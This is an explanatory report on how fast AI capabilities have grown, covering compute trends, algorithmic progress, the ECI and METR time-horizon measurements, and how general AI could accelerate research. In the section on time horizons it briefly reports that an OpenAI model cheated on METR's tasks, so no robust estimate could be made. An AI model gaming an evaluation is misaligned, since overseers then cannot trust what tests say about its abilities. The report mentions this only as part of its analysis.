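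The growth rate of compute rose nearly fourfold, but it rose only once. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time would have kept shortening after 2010, but it has stayed between five and six months for most of the series. Epoch AI found that growth among the largest models slowed once training runs passed about 10²² operations. It tentatively suggests that developers could at first use small clusters of chips and enlarge them quickly, but that bigger runs needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

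Shorter stretches of the same record have led people to both overestimate and underestimate growth. Sevilla and colleagues describe a 2018 analysis of 15 systems that found compute doubling every 3.4 months. Three years later another analyst concluded that growth had stalled, based on an estimate that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. In Epoch AI's later list the ratio is nearly 500. We can't judge whether growth is speeding up from a trend that depends so much on one uncertain estimate.

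### How much of the rise is money

Developers have had bigger budgets, better chips and better methods. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. The product, 5.2, is close to the fivefold growth in compute. Counted in doublings, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips, though the chip figure covers only the years since 2023.

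Developers have spent the money on more chips and on running them for longer. The number of chips accounts for 40 to 48 per cent of the growth in compute, depending on how many of the top models Epoch AI includes. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because running them beyond that is a poor use of resources.

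Progress in methods is harder to measure. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared language models from different years and estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000, halving it about every 8 months. (A 22,000-fold reduction spread evenly over eleven years is closer to a halving every 9 months.) The estimate did not identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

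Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, which remove one improvement at a time from a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to do equally well. Most improvements cut compute by less than half. The separate reductions multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a small model with all the improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, an older kind of language network that reads text one word at a time. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, they could account for only about 76-fold progress, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

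Their answer is that some inventions save more as models get bigger. Suppose the old method's error, above the minimum that no model can beat, falls with compute C as a·C^(−α), and the new method's as b·C^(−β). Let f be the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one. Setting the two errors equal gives

a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

f = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

f is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and grows with C if β is larger. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's exponent was clearly larger. Its advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. They calculate that a modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow 63 per cent a year if compute grew 4.1-fold a year. This implies that f rises roughly as C^0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute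 slightly more than doubles the advantage.

Extrapolated to a typical 2023 compute budget, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, adds a further factor of 3.7. An earlier rule had put too much of the compute into size. Everything else in the reconstruction adds a factor of only 2.6. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the total when it is measured in doublings.

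For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade when chips improved about 32-fold. Measured progress depends on the baseline as well as the scale. A popular design, the mixture of experts, uses only part of the network for each word and saves about half the compute compared with an ordinary transformer at any size. If developers keep enlarging such models without inventing anything, their efficiency rises exponentially compared with an LSTM but stays the same compared with an ordinary transformer. Measured algorithmic efficiency can therefore keep rising exponentially for years after the last new idea.

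The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The result is also sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, which better tuning might improve, and the study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. The reconstruction is still a factor of 6.5 below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from an error in the older estimate, which a critic cited by Gundlach and colleagues thinks could be about ten times too high.

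*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress in methods has depended on scale, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large models because their employers were building large models. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for savings at small scale and found them. The experiments can't rule this out, because they measure the methods people invented, not those they would have invented with a different amount of compute.

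In recent years, spending accounted for about half of the doublings, methods for just under a third, and chips for the rest. This estimate combines Epoch AI's figures for growth in spending and chip performance with Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.1-fold annual growth in methods. It is rough because the figures cover different years and much of what methods contributed depended on spending.

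### Chess and other long records

Chess has one of the longest measured records of any ability. Playing strength is measured in Elo ratings, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76 per cent. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* records that the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list for 1984 had a rating of 1631, about the level of a good club player. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the top rating rose in a nearly straight line from then until 2018, with no jump as large as ten years of normal progress. The biggest jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association introduced both faster computers and a much stronger program.

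Chess programs passed the best human players during this period, and their ratings kept rising at the same rate. A steady gain in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year, so the straight line doesn't show slow progress. Much of the gain came from better software. *A closer look at chess scalings* estimates that modern programs could reach a given strength on hardware about ten years older, with a hundredth to a thousandth of the compute that older programs needed.

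*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) made the same comparison more widely, covering programs for chess and Go, logic puzzles, factoring, physics simulation, scheduling-type optimisation problems and machine learning. Improvement was mostly incremental, and better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. The 20-fold and 32-fold gains that Gundlach and colleagues give for small models fall in the same range, so the balance between algorithms and hardware may have changed little outside the largest models.

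The machine learning results in that study show the risk of extrapolating from a long trend. According to AI Impacts' summary, accuracy had shown "steeply diminishing progress" over recent decades, apart from a recent improvement in some vision tasks. AlexNet had won the 2012 ImageNet contest the year before. A forecaster who extended the long trend in 2013 would have missed nearly everything that followed, and the recent improvement in vision was better evidence of what was coming.

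Sudden jumps do happen in other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts searched 38 trends for events that brought more than a century of progress at once, and found ten. Explosives became about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons improved on them by a factor of over 2,000. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, contained a large jump, though the ImageNet data covered only two years before AlexNet. Grace chose many of the trends because people had suggested that they contained jumps, so the proportion with jumps, about a third, is an upper limit for technology in general.

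Two of these cases bear on takeoff. Aeroplanes got faster for years before 1919 without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. When their range reached the width of the ocean, the record speed rose about fourfold at once. An AI that improves steadily could likewise have little effect on some job until it can do the last necessary part, and then take over the whole job. This is perhaps the best support in the history of technology for expecting a sudden change.

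The other case, the size of British warships, is less encouraging for them. Growth was nearly hyperbolic, and the curve pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was close to the curve and about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed their growth rate sharply at least once, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Breaks like the one in AI compute around 2010 are therefore fairly common. After such a break, the best guess is usually that the new rate will continue for a while.

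The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to count ideas directly by compiling a dated list of major insights in AI. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* explains that, to qualify, an insight had to improve what machines could do without using more resources. Users guess what percentage of the necessary insights researchers already have, and the model estimates when the rest will arrive. That guess largely determines the forecast. If insights keep arriving at their average pace since 1956, a user who thinks half have been found should expect to wait another 70 years, and a user who thinks 90 per cent have been found should expect to wait 8. The count also gives every insight equal weight, although in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues one of them, the transformer, accounts for 72 per cent of the gains, measured in doublings.

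### What the record leaves out

People tend to stop calling a problem AI once a machine has solved it. In June 2026 a contributor to a mailing list on internet history wrote that expert systems "were not real AI". Another replied "Rubbish!" and insisted that they had been real AI at the time. Levine (2026), in *History of AI and Internet*, added that writing down how people think was how researchers did AI in the 1970s. A count that leaves out expert systems, route planning and chess will include very few achievements before 2012 and make the rise since then look steeper than it was.

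Failed projects leave little to measure. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems for the 58 years before 2010, about one every three years, compared with about a hundred for the next twelve years. Their early trend line runs straight through both AI winters, but with so few systems, research could have stopped completely for several years in the 1970s without visibly changing the line. A smooth line is therefore poor evidence that progress was smooth.

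Some early work that looked like no progress later proved essential. Backpropagation, the method for training networks with several layers, became popular in the mid-1980s, and by 1998 a network called LeNet could read handwritten digits. In 2012, AlexNet combined much the same ideas with far more data and faster chips. A chart of ImageNet results shows the whole improvement in that year, even though it depended on the earlier work. Today's charts probably miss similar work, but nobody can yet identify it.

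### A change in kind or a change in budget

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, doubt that the field's history is best told in the usual way, as a long preamble followed by a revolution that began around 2012. They suspect that the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and argue that benchmark curves can't answer it.

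They are right about benchmark curves. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player, Fan Hui. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind trained this version with over 100,000 times as much compute as its Atari-playing program from two years earlier. AlphaGo also combined neural networks and search in a new way. A chart of Go ratings would show the same jump whether the extra compute or the new method had caused it.

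The compute record shows that budgets grew enormously after 2010. Without that growth, the models of 2025 would have had only as much compute as those of 2018. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that bigger budgets alone would not have been enough. Without transformers and the Chinchilla rule, a developer in 2023 would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute for the same result, or five more years of compute growth at the usual rate. The effects of budget and method can't be fully separated, because transformers helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones.

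"A change in kind" could also mean a change from specialized to general machines. Deep Blue could only play chess, while a current model can play chess, write a contract and prove a theorem. This may be the most important development of the seventy years, but none of the long data series measures it; the chess ratings would look the same if chess programs were still the only AI.

Franco and colleagues add that people still contribute as much as before when systems learn more, but their work has moved, mostly to places where nobody records it. In an expert system, people's work was visible in the rules they wrote. For AlexNet, people sorted more than a million photographs by hand, and neither the compute figure nor the error rate includes that work. Part of what looks like machines learning faster is therefore unrecorded human work.

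### How far the record supports the steep-rise argument

Most of AI's achievements are recent, though the way people count them somewhat exaggerates how recent they are. The claim is most accurate for training compute and general usefulness, and it is false for chess.

The claim that the rise has a lasting cause is much weaker. The biggest cause has been spending, and growth of 3.5-fold a year means a thousandfold increase in about five and a half years, which no company can keep up for long. Growth already shows signs of slowing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. New methods could make up for slower spending, but the most valuable ones have been rare and have needed large budgets to produce their gains.

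The long series offer no evidence on whether general intelligence will arrive while the rise lasts, because none of them measures distance from it. Their closest evidence on whether progress would speed up afterwards comes from chess, where programs passed the world champion and kept improving at the same rate. That counts a little against the idea that human level is a threshold in itself. But people were still writing the chess programs, so chess doesn't show whether progress would speed up once AI systems did the research.

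## Whether AI capabilities have sped up since 2024

Progress sped up markedly in 2024 on two newer measures of what general AI models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of tests into one score, and the time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. Both measure general capability more directly than training compute and spending, which are inputs to AI, or a chess rating, which covers only one skill. Researchers disagree about how much of AI has sped up and whether progress will accelerate further.

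### How the ECI combines many tests

On any one test, models tend to go from near zero to near the maximum within a few years, so a single test can't track progress for long. The ECI links many tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related mathematics index. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

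P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and e is now the base of natural logarithms. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The ECI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

If a question has difficulty b = 2 and discrimination a = 1, a model with an ability of 2 has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right, a model with 3 has 73 per cent and a model with 4 has 88 per cent. If a is 2, the chance at an ability of 3 is already 88 per cent. A harder question with b = 6 and a = 1 gives almost no information about the first model, which gets it right 2 per cent of the time, but it is useful for ranking models with abilities of 5 or 6. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known results. A model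 from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but they can be compared through the models released between them.

The formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's higher score doesn't mean it is 15 per cent better. As with chess ratings, a straight line on the chart means the odds of success on a given test are growing exponentially.

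### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, introduced the other yardstick in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

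P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. P is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 per cent when t equals h, which METR calls the 50 per cent time horizon.

An AI agent's chance of success usually falls slowly as tasks get longer. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* quotes early estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks with 50 per cent reliability and 1-hour tasks with 80 per cent, which implies a β of about 0.5. A user who needed 80 per cent reliability would therefore have had to give it tasks one-fourteenth as long as those it could complete half the time.

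METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of every kind of two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, like new employees, so someone who already knew it would often have been quicker.

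### The change in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a smaller speed-up in METR's time horizon, which grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024. The usual explanation is that reasoning models arrived and developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated start of the ECI speed-up, so either that estimate is imprecise or something else also contributed.

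An update with data to 1 September 2026 gives 6 points a year for older models and 14 for reasoning models. The speed-up now looks larger, 2.3 times rather than 1.9, partly because Epoch AI started the older trend at GPT-4. GPT-4 was so far ahead in March 2023 that it led the index for about a year, and starting from such a high score makes the older trend rise more slowly.

On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks, which showed the horizon doubling every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. On the original tasks, it doubled every 5.4 months (165 days) over the same period. About two-fifths of the fall from 7 months to 4.3 therefore comes from changing the tasks, and the rest from faster progress.

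Since the change, the ECI has risen at a fairly even pace. The record rose by 14.8 points a year between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. This comparison is sensitive to the starting model. Starting from o1, released three months after o1-mini, would lower the first figure to 11.5 and make progress appear to accelerate. No model had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August 2026, but there have been gaps of nearly three months between records before. The trend line, if extended, reaches 169 in early December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 165 to 175 for the next record.

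### The time horizon runs out of tasks

The time horizon rose faster in early 2026 than even people who follow it closely expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20. The record was then about 5 hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had put Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours.

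Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Results for the best models also depend increasingly on statistical details. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent and barely changed older ones.

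In May METR published a time-horizon estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In June it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability, though it judged the model roughly on trend. Later that month METR gave up on producing a robust estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

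METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the first results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them as continued exponential growth in some abilities, with weaker performance on tasks that need judgment. The same month, METR called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. So progress was still fast in autumn 2026, but METR's measurements were at their least precise, which made it harder to tell whether the trend was changing.

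### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful attempt so far to find the shape of the curve. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. To each it fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t is time:

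| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Differs between the two groups |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two that meet | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
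| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted the results of later models. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the data. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. Epoch AI also left out single models, or stretches covering a tenth of the record, to check whether a different curve would then predict best.

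Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. On these three measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, and there was no sign of a speed-up. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. However, the WeirdML record from before reasoning models covers only about a year, so the analysis could have missed a modest change.

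The winning curve relies on hindsight. Epoch AI sorted the models into reasoning and non-reasoning after it was known that reasoning models had changed the trend, so a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the separate line for reasoning models. The curve's success is good evidence about what happened, but weaker evidence that the next two years will follow that line, because another invention could change the trend again.

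The result is mild evidence against a singularity. The logarithm of the time horizon follows two straight lines, which means that the doubling time shortened once, as it did for training compute around 2010, but has not kept shortening as hyperbolic growth requires. In its 2025 paper, METR also found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola, though few of the models in that comparison were reasoning models.

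But the study doesn't rule out a singularity. On each measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the best one, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. The study's hyperbola, b/(t₀ − t), is also unusually steep. If the horizon itself followed the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to population, its logarithm would rise as −ln(t₀ − t), a gentler curve that was not among the eight tested.

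The data may be too noisy to show whether the doubling time is shrinking. Suppose it starts at 4 months and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. After 20 months the horizon would be about three times as long as if the doubling time had stayed at 4 months. The interval for Mythos Preview is wider than that difference, running from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of more than six.

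### One speed-up or several

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that people were counting one event twice. On this account, OpenAI began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and came to dominate the record, while Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research. But agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same gain from training reasoning models, Anthropic a year later.

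Epoch AI's scores broadly support this account of Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year up to Fable 5. If Anthropic stays in the lead and keeps up that pace, the overall record will have sped up twice after all. But neither of the two Anthropic models scored since then has beaten Fable 5. The better one, Claude Opus 5, came out in July and scored 161.6.

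In spring 2026, when Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of trend on programming tasks, Benjamin Todd considered whether AI progress had sped up. He thought chance or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation than a real acceleration, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and so was probably about five times as large. A developer that suddenly trains a much larger model gets future progress early and can't repeat the step every few months. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases beat the trend on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above the trend line and Fable 5 scored half a point above it, both well within the normal scatter.

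The trend in pretraining loss has changed much more sharply. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

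gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research and a backlog of unused compute paid off together. This would be catching up, and the steep part would end when the backlog ran out. gw presents it as the explanation to beat, not as established fact, and the timing fits.

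The loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR researchers observed on 5 December that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing at length before they answer, which a test of next-text prediction doesn't measure. This is only a hypothesis, but so far the break appears only in OpenAI's loss, not in the general capability scores.

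### Programming, mathematics and other work

All three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

METR's November tasks partly support this warning. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several powers of ten. It also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it passes.

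Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes this objection most forcefully, comparing benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about the work their own staff give to AI. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives about 27 hours at 80 per cent reliability for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

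Naam created part of the gap by using a 27-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability, which METR has never measured. METR does not trust its tasks at that length. It also expects a large difference in level on messy work, and two curves can be far apart and still rise at the same speed. The slower growth is stronger evidence against a general acceleration, but the record covers only four months at one company.

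### Paying more for each answer

Reasoning models use more compute per question than older models did because they write out their reasoning first. If a developer gets a better score by letting a model think for ten times as long, the improvement is real, but it comes from spending more on each answer. Such gains will stop when further thinking costs more than the answer is worth. Epoch AI can't separate this explanation from the others because developers began spending more on each answer, using more reinforcement learning and training models to reason in writing within the same few months. The trend on WeirdML, where more attempts can't raise a model's score, has stayed steady, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

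One way to test whether recent gains come only from longer reasoning at answer time is to forbid written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* did this with the same tasks that earlier work had used to forecast no-CoT time horizons from data up to April 2026. The median forecast was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from autumn 2026, probably already manages between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the tasks. But longer written reasoning can't explain a gain measured without it, so at least some of the recent progress is in the model itself.

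### A flaw the two yardsticks could share

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of acceleration if both measures share the same flaw. Both rely on an assumption about how much harder some tasks are than others. If models reach a range of tasks that look harder but are barely harder for an AI, steady improvement will appear on the chart as a sudden acceleration.

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian refitted the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's trend, the best models passed through this easy stretch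 between about 2023 and the end of 2024, so some of the measured speed-up in those years may be an illusion.

The flat stretch can't explain why the horizon then grew from about 2 hours with GPT-5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6 in six months. It can't explain the ECI's acceleration either, because the ECI doesn't use human times. Epoch AI also used the ECI's formula for its WeirdML index, which showed no acceleration, so the formula alone does not produce one. The measures sometimes disagree, though. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the ECI, but according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes on METR's original tasks. That is about twice as long as GPT-5's.

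Errors in the human timings have only a modest effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adjusted for people who failed, tasks that few people attempted and task lengths that METR had guessed. The horizons moved by as much as a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The available data can't show whether METR gave its harder tasks to better workers. If it did, it would have recorded those tasks as too short and made recent growth look slower than it was.

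Both measures rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers and track the same few leading models, including GPT-4, whose long lead flattens the start of both curves. Their agreement makes a speed-up on such tasks very likely, but it is weak evidence of a speed-up in other kinds of work.

### The falling cost of a given score

In September 2026 Epoch AI also estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This estimate holds performance fixed and tracks the cheapest way to reach it, whereas the ECI and the time horizon track the best performance available, regardless of cost. A 13-fold fall in cost therefore doesn't mean that AI has become 13 times better. If a developer made last year's model 13 times cheaper but no more capable, the record ECI score would not change.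 A 13-fold fall every year is also a steady exponential decline, with the cost halving about every 3.2 months, so it is not in itself an acceleration.

The price does matter to the objection about spending, because gains that developers first achieved by paying for more computation per task may be cheap the next year. The price also determines how many copies of a capable model a developer can afford to run at once.

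## Why more general AI could speed up the discovery of new knowledge

A developer who runs a million copies of a model gains a million researchers only if each copy can do a researcher's whole job. Much of the AI that scientists used before language models could do only one part of that job. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It does this very well, and has predicted more than 200 million shapes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year.

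AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but someone developing a cancer drug needs that at only one point in the project. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) lists some of the other steps. Researchers have to identify the mutation behind the cancer, work out how the protein behaves in the cell, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold doesn't do these things, and it doesn't help with research in unrelated fields such as history.

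We can therefore measure generality by the share of a research project's steps that one system can do, and by the range of fields in which it can do them. AlphaFold scores low on both. In almost any field, a current general model can attempt most steps of a project that needs no laboratory, though it does some of them badly. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) divides biomedical research into nine steps, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical.

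### Four routes from generality to discovery

An AI that can do every step of a research project saves the time the project would otherwise spend waiting for people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each review. They also report that BioResearcher, an automated system for biomedical studies that need only a computer, went from literature search to finished experiment in about 8 hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people. They warn that such figures often come from favourable set-ups, and that a fair comparison must include the time spent checking the results.

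A general model can also combine ideas from distant fields. As knowledge accumulates, each person can learn a smaller share of it, so researchers specialise more narrowly. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. The burden is much smaller for a model trained on the literature of every field. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss a possible "abstraction barrier", in which AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could have arrived at general relativity. Even if they are right, recombination alone could produce many discoveries.

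Unlike human researchers, AI models can be copied. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a scientist, while a copy of a model starts with everything the original has learned. Developers can run copies day and night, speed them up with more compute, and share what one copy learns with all the others. Adding researchers has diminishing returns, because people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up research only about thirtyfold. Copies of a single model might do worse if they all tend to have the same ideas. They might also do better, because some of the loss attributed to duplication may come from a fall in average ability as more people become researchers, which wouldn't happen with copies.

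AI can also improve research tools. Once a model has written a good simulator or a faster algorithm, every later project can use it, including those run by people. But better tools don't necessarily lead to ever faster progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved time for researchers, including the engineers who designed the next photocopier, but photocopiers did not improve faster and faster, because the time saved was too small a part of the engineers' work.

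### Why the last steps matter most

Suppose a project takes one year and AI can do a share *a* of the work *s* times faster. That part now takes a/s years and the rest still takes 1 − a, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, with the work that still needs human thought as the slow part. Some values are:

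| Share of the work AI does | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

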